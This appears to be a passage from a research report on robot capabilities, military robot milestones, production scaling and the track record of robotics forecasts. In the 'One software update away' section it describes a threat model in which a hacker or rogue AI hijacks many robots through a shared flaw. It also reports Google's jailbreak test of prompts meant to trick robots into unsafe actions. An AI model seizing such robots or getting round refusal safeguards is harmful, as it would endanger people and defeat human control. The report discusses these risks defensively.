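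The BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers organise, gives an absolute score. Entrants in 2025 had to complete 50 household tasks in simulated homes, with 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. The original π0.5 scored 20.5% on another benchmark, MolmoSpaces, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*.

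These scores are far below those the companies report. Part of the gap comes from the tests, since simulated rooms look slightly different from the real ones the models were trained on, and the tasks in BEHAVIOR last several minutes. π0.5 is also more than a year and a half old. But the companies mostly report results on tasks they have prepared their models for, and an army would care more about how well the models do on tasks they weren't prepared for.

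### Language models in charge of a robot

Some experiments skip the VLA and use an ordinary language model to issue the robot's commands. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real workplaces, published Butter-Bench in October 2025. In this test, language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and lidar to deliver butter in an office. The models had to find the right package, detect when the person who wanted it had moved, and wait until someone took it. The robot already had commands for driving to a point, so the test required almost no dexterity. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 40% on average, while people who used the same robot scored 95%. A version of Gemini that Google trained specially for robots scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

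This was a test of planning and common sense, the abilities that language models are expected to bring to robots, and the models did badly. The result shows that a model could write excellent code in 2025 and still get lost in an office. But several generations of models have followed, and general models have improved at spatial reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 would do.

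Project Fetch, which Anthropic published in November 2025, tested whether Claude could help people with no background in robotics program a robot. Eight Anthropic employees formed two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had to make a four-legged Unitree robot fetch a beach ball, first with a controller and then with software they wrote themselves. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other team completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, a tedious job with confusing instructions online. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself.

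Each team had only four people, so much of the time difference could come from who was on which team. It still suggests that general AI can also speed up robotics by helping the engineers. By November 2026 Google was using its general model Gemini 4 Argon to build thousands of simulated trials from a recording of a real scene and to help researchers find out from video why a task failed. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that robots can now learn new tasks in weeks instead of months.

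### Minutes against hours

The research organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster towards the end. In July 2025 METR tried to extend the method to other fields. The closest to a physical task was driving with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which METR assessed using crowdsourced records of how far cars went between interventions. Its measure for driving doubled about every 20 months, roughly a third of the speed for software.

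No series comparable to the one for driving seems to exist for work with the hands, but demonstrations give a rough idea of what robots can do. In January 2026, Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, and Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Physical Intelligence's robot made espresso for more than half a day, but it was repeating one short task, and a mistake with one cup didn't affect the next. The best language models, by comparison, can finish software tasks that would take a person many hours.

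Suppose a four-minute task takes 300 decisions and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed in half its attempts, the robot has to make the right decision 99.77% of the time. An hour-long task at the same pace takes 4,500 decisions and requires 99.985% accuracy for the same success rate. Robots that notice and repair their mistakes can succeed with lower accuracy, so Google's work on tracking progress may matter more for long tasks than better hands.

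### Is touch the missing piece?

The optimistic view is that robots have long had adequate bodies and lacked only the software to control them. The strongest evidence for this is how well people do when they control the robots themselves. In Butter-Bench, people scored 95% with the same robot vacuum cleaner on which the best model scored 40%. In BEHAVIOR, people had completed the tasks with the same simulated robot body to produce the demonstrations, so the body does not explain why the winning entry reached only 26%. If software could control robots as well as people can, many existing robots would become far more useful without new hardware.

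Optimists also expect AI to do a growing share of the research that produces this software, and Google's use of Argon is an early example. The simulated part of the work could speed up enormously, but people still have to build robot hands, test them until they break and find out why they broke. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) call the ability of general models to run robots "astonishing", though Brady is on the team that developed Google's robot models. They quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at DeepMind, who says that three years ago he would have said robots would probably not be part of daily life in his lifetime. Two years ago he would have said maybe ten years, and now he says five to ten, which is still well beyond two years.

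Brooks thinks the optimists have overlooked touch. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors and that people rely on them constantly. In one experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He argues that speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures in a useful form. They have no comparable experience with touch, and a video of someone tying a shoelace doesn't record how hard the fingers pressed, so more video can't supply that information.

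Google's bulb test fits his argument rather well. Its five-fingered hand could unscrew what was apparently a bulb 92% of the time but screw it in only 36% of the time. To screw in a bulb, the hand has to feel when the threads meet, while unscrewing mostly takes a firm grip and a twist. Tesla's trouble with failing touch sensors also suggests that he has identified a real problem. Rachman and colleagues concede that mechanical hands fall far short of human ones.

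Other results count against the strong version of Brooks's claim. Apollo 2 has tied a bow in a ribbon, which his argument implies should require much better touch. *HuGe* lists connector insertion and small-part assembly among the tasks that fixed-base arms can already do autonomously. Touch data may not stay scarce either. Infobae reports training on 5,000 hours of touch recordings from China that several kinds of robot can share, although it is the only source for this detail. People who steer robots through cameras can also do a lot of useful work slowly, even though they often feel little or nothing through the controls.

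The evidence suggests that control is the main limit on fairly coarse work, such as moving boxes or finding a way through an office, and that touch becomes the limit when work has to be fine, fast and reliable at once. General AI should therefore help the coarse work first. Brooks also leaves room for progress with hands. In 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He also says that no laboratory has yet shown a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Infantry have to get around houses where furniture is also piled against the doors.

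### Which military jobs need hands

General-purpose AI could help with driving and aiming long before anyone solves dexterity, because neither task requires fingers. A vehicle that drives itself across contested terrain (milestone 2) has wheels, and an electrical signal can fire a gun in a powered mount (milestone 3). Self-driving cars took so long partly because of rare situations, and a model trained on internet data has at least some information about smoke, floods and fallen cables before the vehicle encounters them.

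A general-purpose model could also help a robot recognise surrender. If the model already connects a white cloth or a dropped rifle with giving up, engineers may not have to simulate every way a frightened person behaves. This would make the decision to fire better informed, but the model would have to identify surrender correctly within a second or two, in bad light, while some enemies faked it. A chatbot's ability to describe a photograph does not show that it could do this.

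The model would also have to run on the robot. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds delay and fails when the enemy cuts the link. Smaller models can run on the robot itself. Multiverse Computing says it has shrunk π0.5 by 60%, enough to fit on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. It reports a higher score on MolmoSpaces than the original's, 30.8%. Even if that is right, the smaller model still fails most of the time.

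An armed humanoid under human control (milestone 4) wouldn't need a working trigger finger if engineers bolted the gun to its arm. Clearing a building, which is part of milestone 5, takes far more dexterity. An army could reduce the dexterity needed by blowing the doors open and having soldiers follow the robot in to do the rest. That might save lives, but the robot would do only the first few minutes of the infantry's job.

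### One software update away

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND focus more on how many robots will already exist when capable software arrives than on when a capable robot will first appear. They warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an adversary with advanced AI. In their scenario, people buy robots for ordinary jobs while AI improves separately, and a hacker or a rogue AI then uses a flaw that many robots share to give them all new instructions. The danger could therefore rise suddenly, even if no one built more robots.

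The same could happen with robots that states build for war. An army could buy humanoids that only carry boxes, keep them for several years, and then receive software that makes them much better at fighting. Milestones 5 and 6 would then arrive almost together. Google adapted one model to very different robots with fewer than 200 examples each, which makes such an upgrade more plausible. But software can't add touch sensors to a fingertip or cool an overheating motor, so an update would help most where the body was already good enough. It could improve a supply vehicle's driving overnight, but it wouldn't fix a humanoid's clumsy hands.

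To reduce the risk, Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the hardware its job requires. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do little harm, and a robot without a powerful computer can't run a large model by itself. They also suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and banning civilian sales of armed, generally capable robots that run AGI. They admit these restrictions would cost money and be hard to enforce. Humanoids are the hardest case because companies build each one to do many jobs.

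Google is working on a narrower defence, which is to make the AI refuse dangerous orders. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak test consists of 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something unsafe. UA.News reports that a system with Argon resisted 98.8% of them, compared with 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, while Infobae gives 99.5% and 82%. The outlets may be describing different measures, and all four figures are Google's own. At 98.8%, about 18 of the 1,500 prompts would still work, and an attacker can keep trying. The defence also doesn't stop anyone who can replace the robot's software, including an army that owns the robot.

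## How fast robot production could grow

Engineers can copy new software to thousands of robots in a day, but each additional robot needs its own motors, gears and hours of assembly. An army of robot infantry (milestone 6) would therefore come long after the first robot that could do an infantry soldier's job (milestone 5). The delay depends on factories and suppliers, which are easier to study in advance than breakthroughs in AI.

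*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) is a study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, which makes demand for them almost unlimited. They then ask how quickly ordinary managers and workers could meet that demand.

### What factories make now

The table gives their estimates for 2025. The doubling times come from the trend between 2022 and 2025.

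| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend that far out, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers so far also want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are weak evidence of demand for useful ones. They still give the trend some weight, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage and makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines.

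They trust the trend for quadrupeds more. Customers already use these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut the price of a basic model to about $1,600, over 90% below Boston Dynamics' prices.

Humanoid robot output has kept growing rapidly in 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter alone (ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026)), about as many as were installed in all of 2025 (Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). The total for the first nine months of 2026 was over 38,000 (Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026)). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and output will have doubled about every seven months since 2025. Growth between the first half of 2026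 and the third quarter was a little slower, with output doubling about every eight months.

Other counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint gives 22,000 humanoids worldwide and Smart Analytics Global 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)). For 2025, estimates range from Omdia's 13,000 (China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026)) to about 18,000 from the research firm IDC (CGTN (2026)). Tesla was reportedly making several hundred robots a week by August but is not among Counterpoint's five largest makers, so Counterpoint's count probably leaves out robots that companies keep for themselves.

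Analysts have underestimated humanoid shipments for 2026, while at least one manufacturer has greatly overestimated its own. Morgan Stanley forecast 14,000 humanoids for China at the start of the year, then raised this to 28,000 and in June to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots this year (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026)), but Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 humanoids in nine months. By September it had produced only 20,000 since its founding, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

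Few of these robots resemble a soldier in size or in the work they do. Only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, and IDC's figure for industry revenue works out at about $24,000 per robot. In the first half of 2026, over 60% of humanoids went into entertainment, research and collecting training data, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Counterpoint had forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks and shops. An army has little use for robots that greet visitors, but the suppliers and trained workers who produce them could help to make other robots.

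### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime, to estimate how much a new one could speed up production. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after each surge. The last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
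| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

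They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber, which is higher, and drones, which are lower. The drone figure looks too low for attack drones alone, whose production grew from small workshops to over two million a year. It may cover drones of all kinds.

Quadruped output that doubles every 10 months grows 2.3-fold a year. An acceleration of 1.4 would raise this to 3.2-fold, or a doubling about every seven months, and an acceleration of 2.2 would shorten the doubling time to about five months. Denain and Rivière give a doubling time of five to eight months. They admit that the cases could understate growth, because robots that replaced human labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, or overstate it, because governments in the Second World War could order whole industries to change what they made.

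### Factories

A sudden order for robots cannot raise output much until new factories open. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot maker in China could do this in six to nine months at best, though 10 to 12 is more usual there. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant can take as little as six to ten months, so conversion is much more attractive there.

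Floor space is a relatively small obstacle. Denain and Rivière assume that a mature factory could make about one humanoid a year per square metre, close to the figure for car plants. At that rate, a plant the size of Tesla's in Texas could make roughly half a million a year. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 such plants, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. The assumption is optimistic for present methods, because it rests on Agility's target of 10,000 robots a year for its American factory, discounted by 40%. That factory now makes 150 to 500 a year.

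### Why reducers set the limit

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint.

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, whereas a knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy body. A reducer trades speed for torque. For example, with a 50:1 reducer, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute with one newton-metre of torque can turn a joint 60 times a minute with almost 50 newton-metres. The reducer's gears have to fit to within micrometres, because a little slack at the hip causes a large error at the foot.

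A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. To find the ceiling on production, Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly supply of each type by the number one robot needs:

- **Planetary reducers**, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs: 3 million a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots.
- **Cycloidal reducers**, common in elbows: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 robots.
- **Strain wave gears**, compact units for wrists and fingers: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million robots.

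The lowest result is the limit, so today's supply allows about 500,000 humanoids a year. Quadrupeds need fewer reducers, so their limit is higher, at about 750,000 a year.

The real limits are lower, since the calculation assumes that robot makers get the whole world supply. Dexterous hands, which an infantry robot needs far more than a warehouse robot does, would lower them further. The calculation assumes simple hands, and Denain and Rivière say that very dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers per robot or more. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, the ceiling would fall to about 210,000 robots.

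But reducers can be made without the clean rooms that computer chips need, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect supply to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics*, an investor newsletter, estimates that even in its most optimistic near-term case, humanoids would use only about 40% of the capacity to make strain wave gears.

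Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 500,000 takes about five doublings. At six months per doubling, that would take two and a half years from 2025, until roughly the start of 2028. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was already equivalent to 64,000 a year, which leaves three doublings. At the slower recent pace of eight months per doubling, output would reach 500,000 a year in the summer of 2028. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 only in 2030, which assumes that growth slows to about one doubling a year.

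### A surge at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where humanoid growth slows to a doubling every nine months. At the end of 2027, output is about 200,000 a year, and robots become so useful that demand surges. Based on historical accelerations alone, output would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After accounting for the limits on factories and reducers, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simple hands. For quadrupeds, they consider 2 to 5 million clearly achievable.

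The lower humanoid range requires output to double only every nine to twelve months. That is slower than today's rate, so the range is fairly believable as an estimate of what factories could build. The assumed surge is the weak point, because if robots are still clumsy at the end of 2027, customers will have no reason to order millions, and the scenario will start later or not at all.

### Could car factories make a billion robots?

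Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a much higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* He calculates that converted car factories might produce about a billion robots a year within five years. The car industry makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. At 80 kilograms per robot, that weight equals 1.7 billion robots, and Todd assumes that converting the factories would lose half of this capacity.

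The estimate assumes that car factories could switch fairly easily to making the same weight of robots. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up*, commenters object that a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, and that people would still want cars. Todd replies that half the factories would still make half a billion robots. That is a fair answer about factory space, but it doesn't address the supply of parts. At six planetary reducers each, a billion robots a year would need six billion reducers, 2,000 times the present annual supply. But Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise supply 10- to 30-fold.

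Todd's timetable also requires output to grow tenfold every year for five years. One commenter estimates that American combat aircraft production grew that fast for only a year or two before slowing to about a doubling a year, and Todd accepts the point. He also says that without the car factories, doubling output every year would take 17 years to get from 10,000 robots to a billion, though he expects advanced AI to shorten this.

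In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether robots are ready for mass production. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He agrees that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts, but says durability is not. If an elbow motor wears out after a week, making more robots mostly creates more repair work. Cotra, a researcher at METR, expects faster growth, partly because she suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware.

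### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion*, a research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for the organisation Forethought, considers what happens once robots can do all the work of making robots, including the mines, machine tools and factories. It estimates that the number of robots in the world could at first double about once a year.

Davidson and Hadshar use two calculations to estimate how fast robot production could grow. The first starts with American manufacturing, whose annual output is worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. If all that output went into making more of them, they would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that excellent AI management could cut this to a year or less. The second calculation assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night as well as the best human workers. It would earn about $240,000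 a year at American wages and pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because a growing robot population would also have to build new factories, then shorten it again to account for cheap AI labour.

Humanoid production is now more than doubling every year, but humanoid makers can draw on an enormous existing industry. In the economy Davidson and Hadshar describe, the factories and mines have to double too. Robots that build robots would therefore make little difference to the production of the first few hundred thousand robots, and much more once there were millions.

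The estimate assumes unlimited cheap AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies, which does not yet exist. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough, and in one passage they give "a few years" for the first doublings instead. They also warn that one slow-growing kind of equipment could limit the growth of everything else. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* argues that energy could be the limit, because solar-powered factories must also produce the energy to make more panels.

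Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express the condition for such growth as a number:

P = (r/δ) × exp(Ka)

Here r is how many new robots each robot produces a year, δ is the share of robots that wear out each year, a is the size of the robot population, and K describes how much a larger population raises each robot's productivity. Growth sustains itself only if P is above 1. While robots are few, the exponential term is close to 1, so each robot must produce more than one new robot during its working life. A robot that lasts three years must contribute more than a third of a new robot each year, counting its share of the parts. Zaccone and colleagues say that no production data yet exist for estimating this.

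### What two years allows

Simple wheeled and tracked robots are the easiest type to produce in much larger numbers by the end of 2028. They have no legs or arms, so they need few precision reducers, and small workshops can expand quickly without purpose-built factories, as they did with attack drones. Ukraine's contracts for the first eight months of 2026 covered more than 22,000 ground robots. Tripling that pace would mean about 100,000 a year, which seems feasible for a country at war, but the army would also have to find people to operate them.

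Quadruped output would approach a million a year in 2028 if it kept doubling every 10 months. But humanoids could compete with quadrupeds for parts. A million quadrupeds and 500,000 humanoids would need about seven million planetary reducers, and doubling today's supply would provide only six million.

Humanoid output could also reach the hundreds of thousands. It would be about 130,000 in 2028 at IDC's growth rate, and several times that at the recent pace. These robots would not meet milestone 6, because they would still lack an infantry soldier's skills. If someone showed a working robot soldier tomorrow, a Chinese maker might have a new plant by the autumn of 2027, leaving a little over a year to increase output before the end of 2028. Tens of thousands of robots by then seem possible, but hundreds of thousands would require nearly everything to go right. A new Western plant would only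 just be opening at that point, although a converted car factory could start sooner.

Chinese companies would have other advantages. They made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States. It adds that even parts labelled as American depend on Chinese components.

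An army also has to replace the robots it loses. If a robot survives for three months on average, a factory that makes 100,000 a year can keep only about 25,000 in the field.

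## Base rates and current forecasts compared

Robot makers have usually shown their machines on time, as Tesla did with Optimus, but have been late in getting them to work without people nearby. Two developments went faster. Ukraine adopted ground robots quickly because it urgently needed them, and humanoids learned to run sooner than experts had expected, partly because running is relatively easy to simulate and score.

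### Twenty-three dated forecasts

The table lists forecasts about robots and driverless cars with deadlines no more than about five years after they were made. The outcome of each is already known, because the deadline has passed, the promised thing has happened, or it can no longer happen in time. If someone changed a target before its deadline, the table uses the original. The last column shows whether the speaker or the speaker's employer was selling the product.

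| Who and when | Horizon | Criterion | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay | Selling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015 | 2 years | Complete autonomy for cars | Missed | 8 years, read generously | Yes |
| Ford, August 2016 | 5 years | High-volume driverless car in a ride service | Missed | Abandoned | Yes |
| Musk, October 2016 | 14 months | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | Missed | Unclear | Yes |
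| General Motors, November 2017 | 2 years | Commercial robotaxis in dense cities | Missed | 3 years | Yes |
| Waymo, March 2018 | 4 years | Up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars | Missed | About 5 years on its current plan | Yes |
| Musk, April 2019 | 20 months | A million robotaxis | Missed | 6 years so far | Yes |
| Musk, July 2020 | 5 months | Basic level 5 autonomy | Missed | 6 years so far | Yes |
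| Musk, July 2025 | 5 months | Some customers' cars drive unsupervised | Missed | Over a year on the current plan | Yes |
| Waymo, for 2025 | About 1 year | Service in Austin and Atlanta | Met | None | Yes |
| Waymo, for 2026 | About 1 year | Five more cities | Met | None | Yes |
| Musk, August 2021 | 16 months | Optimus prototype | Met | None | Yes |
| Musk, April 2024 | 8 months | Optimus at work in Tesla's factories | Missed | Over a year | Yes |
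| Musk, April 2024 | 20 months | Optimus deliveries to other companies | Missed | About 2 years on the current plan | Yes |
| Musk, January 2025 | 11 months | 10,000 Optimus robots | Missed | Unclear | Yes |
| Tesla, April 2026 | 4 months | Optimus production starts in Fremont | Roughly met | About 2 months | Yes |
| Foundation, November 2025 | 1 month | 100 robots | Apparently missed | At least 8 months | Yes |
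| Foundation, November 2025 | 13 months | 10,000 robots in 2026 | Out of reach | Years at its 2026 capacity | Yes |
| Foundation, March 2026 | 1 month | Phantom 2 | Missed | At least 5 months | Yes |
| AgiBot, 2026 | Under 1 year | At least 40,000 robots in 2026 | Out of reach | Unclear | Yes |
| Morgan Stanley, early 2026 | 1 year | 14,000 humanoids in China | Met, and far too low | None | No |
| Hicks, August 2023 | 2 years | Thousands of autonomous systems | Missed | Secret | No |
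| US Army, by 2025 | 3 years | Robotic Combat Vehicles in service | Cancelled | Will not arrive | No |
| Fedorov, April 2026 | 3 months | Contracts for 25,000 UGVs | Missed | At least 2 months | No |

This comparison omits three forecasts because nobody can score them fairly: McVeigh's robots in every formation, The Custodian's killer robots on the battlefield, and the 3rd Army Corps' plan to replace part of its infantry. Other forecasts have no deadline. RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026) quotes the researcher Robert Tollast as saying that a battle of robot against robot is "a matter of time". He is probably right, but decades without such a battle would not prove him wrong.

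### The share that came true

Five of the 23 forecasts (22%) came true. This count is generous because it includes Tesla's forecast, although production started about two months late, and Morgan Stanley's, although sales exceeded it.

A plain percentage can mislead when there are few cases. If someone has missed three deadlines out of three, the chance of meeting the fourth is presumably low, but it isn't zero. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate. For h hits in n cases, it puts the chance of another hit at

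(h + 1)/(n + 2)

The formula starts by treating every hit rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h hits and n − h misses, the weight on each possible rate is proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and the weighted average rate is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record. Here it gives 6/25, or 24%. If the forecasts were independent, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate was between about 12% and 39%.

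Four of the 12 forecasts for a year ahead or less came true, compared with one of the 11 longer-range forecasts. The longer-range forecast that came true was for a prototype.

Salesmanship doesn't explain the poor record. Companies with something to sell were right in four of 19 cases, and the other speakers in one of four. Hicks and Fedorov had no robots to sell, but they were responsible for the programmes they discussed, which may have made them similarly optimistic.

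### How the reference class changes the answer

| Reference class | Hits | Cases | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 forecasts | 5 | 23 | 24% |
| Company promises | 4 | 19 | 24% |
| Company promises that required new unsupervised abilities | 0 | 10 | 8% |
| Executives' forecasts about self-driving cars, as scored by Brooks | 0 | 18 | 5% |
| American peacetime deadlines for unmanned systems, at any horizon | 0 | 5 | 14% |
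| Ground robots that became regular equipment in the war where an army first tried them | 3 | 5 | 57% |
| Physical tasks in the 2016 survey of AI researchers | 1 | 3 | 40% |

The ten promises about new abilities are the first eight in the long table, all about cars, and Tesla's two from April 2024. Each required the company's machines to do useful work that they could not yet do without supervision. This class is the most relevant to milestone 5, a robot that can do most of an infantry soldier's tasks with no operator.

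The wartime class consists of American bomb-disposal robots, SWORDS, the Uran-9, and Ukraine's supply and armed robots. SWORDS and the Uran-9 were not widely adopted. Because the class measures whether an army adopted a robot, not whether anyone predicted the date correctly, it is a better guide to whether a cheap, remote-controlled machine will spread once soldiers have tried it than to when that will happen. Even in Ukraine the official purchasing target slipped by months, while the peacetime programmes slipped by years or were cancelled.

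One hit out of three is a decent result for the survey, because only about half of median forecasts should come true by their dates.

All these numbers rest on few cases, and the cases are not a random sample. Companies that deliver late get more news coverage than those that deliver on time, because each delay produces another story. If five kept promises are missing from the sample, adding them would raise the estimate from 24% to 37%, which is still less than even odds.

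The cases also depend on each other. Ten of the 23 come from Musk or Tesla, and several of the car forecasts failed because of the same technical problem, so the true uncertainty is wider than the range of 12% to 39%. Leaving out Musk and Tesla gives three hits in 13 cases, or 27% by Laplace's rule, so those two sources don't explain the low rate.

### From a base rate to a probability

A base rate is a starting point, and evidence about the particular forecast should then move it. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 24% is odds of 0.24/0.76, or 0.32. Bayes' rule then says:

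new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among forecasts that come true than among those that fail.

For example, the calculation has three steps for the claim that an armed humanoid under human control will fight in a war by the end of 2028 (milestone 4).

1. **The horizon is about two years.** One of the five hits had a horizon of more than a year, compared with 10 of the 18 misses. Laplace's rule turns these into 29% and 55%, a ratio of 0.52. The odds fall to 0.16, or 14%.
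2. **The robot needs no new autonomy, because a person controls it.** Among the forecasts with longer horizons, the same was true of the one hit and of three of the ten misses. Laplace's rule gives 67% and 33%, a ratio of 2. The odds rise to 0.33, or 25%.
3. **Humanoids have already been to the war.** The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?* says that weapon-related testing of Phantom is reportedly taking place in Ukraine. This is hard to square with Pathak's statement in July that such tests might begin next year. The same article says that the Phantom MK-1 has no battery and can't get up after a fall. A ratio of 1.5 seems fair for this mixed evidence. The odds rise to 0.49, or 33%.

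The last ratio is a judgement. A reader who thinks the reports from Ukraine are worthless would use 1 and stay at 25%, while one who finds them very convincing might use 3 and get 50%. The other two ratios come from counts so small that a single extra hit would change them a lot. The main benefit of the method is that people who disagree have to say which piece of evidence they disagree about.

### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

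Research on military forecasting looks much more encouraging at first. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 forecasts about ground warfare from the 1990s, most of them for 2020. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average score was 0.76.

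This is more than three times the hit rate for robots and cars, but the test was far easier. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in a developed country had built a system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or used it even experimentally. One of the forecasts was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and six of the eight scientists who scored it called it entirely true. The Uran-9 met this standard because Russia had used it in Syria, although it worked badly there. The forecasters also had 20 years or more for each technology to appear, so an error of several years might not matter. Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were too vague and removed caveats from the rest. They didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee.

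Their most useful finding for robots is that forecasts were more accurate about information than about physical effects. Forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. They cite an earlier study by Albright, which found that forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than about 50% correct in other fields. An infantry robot needs both kinds of technology, so forecasters will probably predict its ability to recognise a target more accurately than its ability to climb over a wall.

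Accuracy is much lower when the forecaster must also get the date right. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast horizon. For a two-year forecast, that means within about seven months of the predicted date. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, and only 14% of longer ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises research that examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Shorter horizons and quantitative methods both helped. That is a reason to trust projections of robot production more than predictions of what the robots will be able to do.

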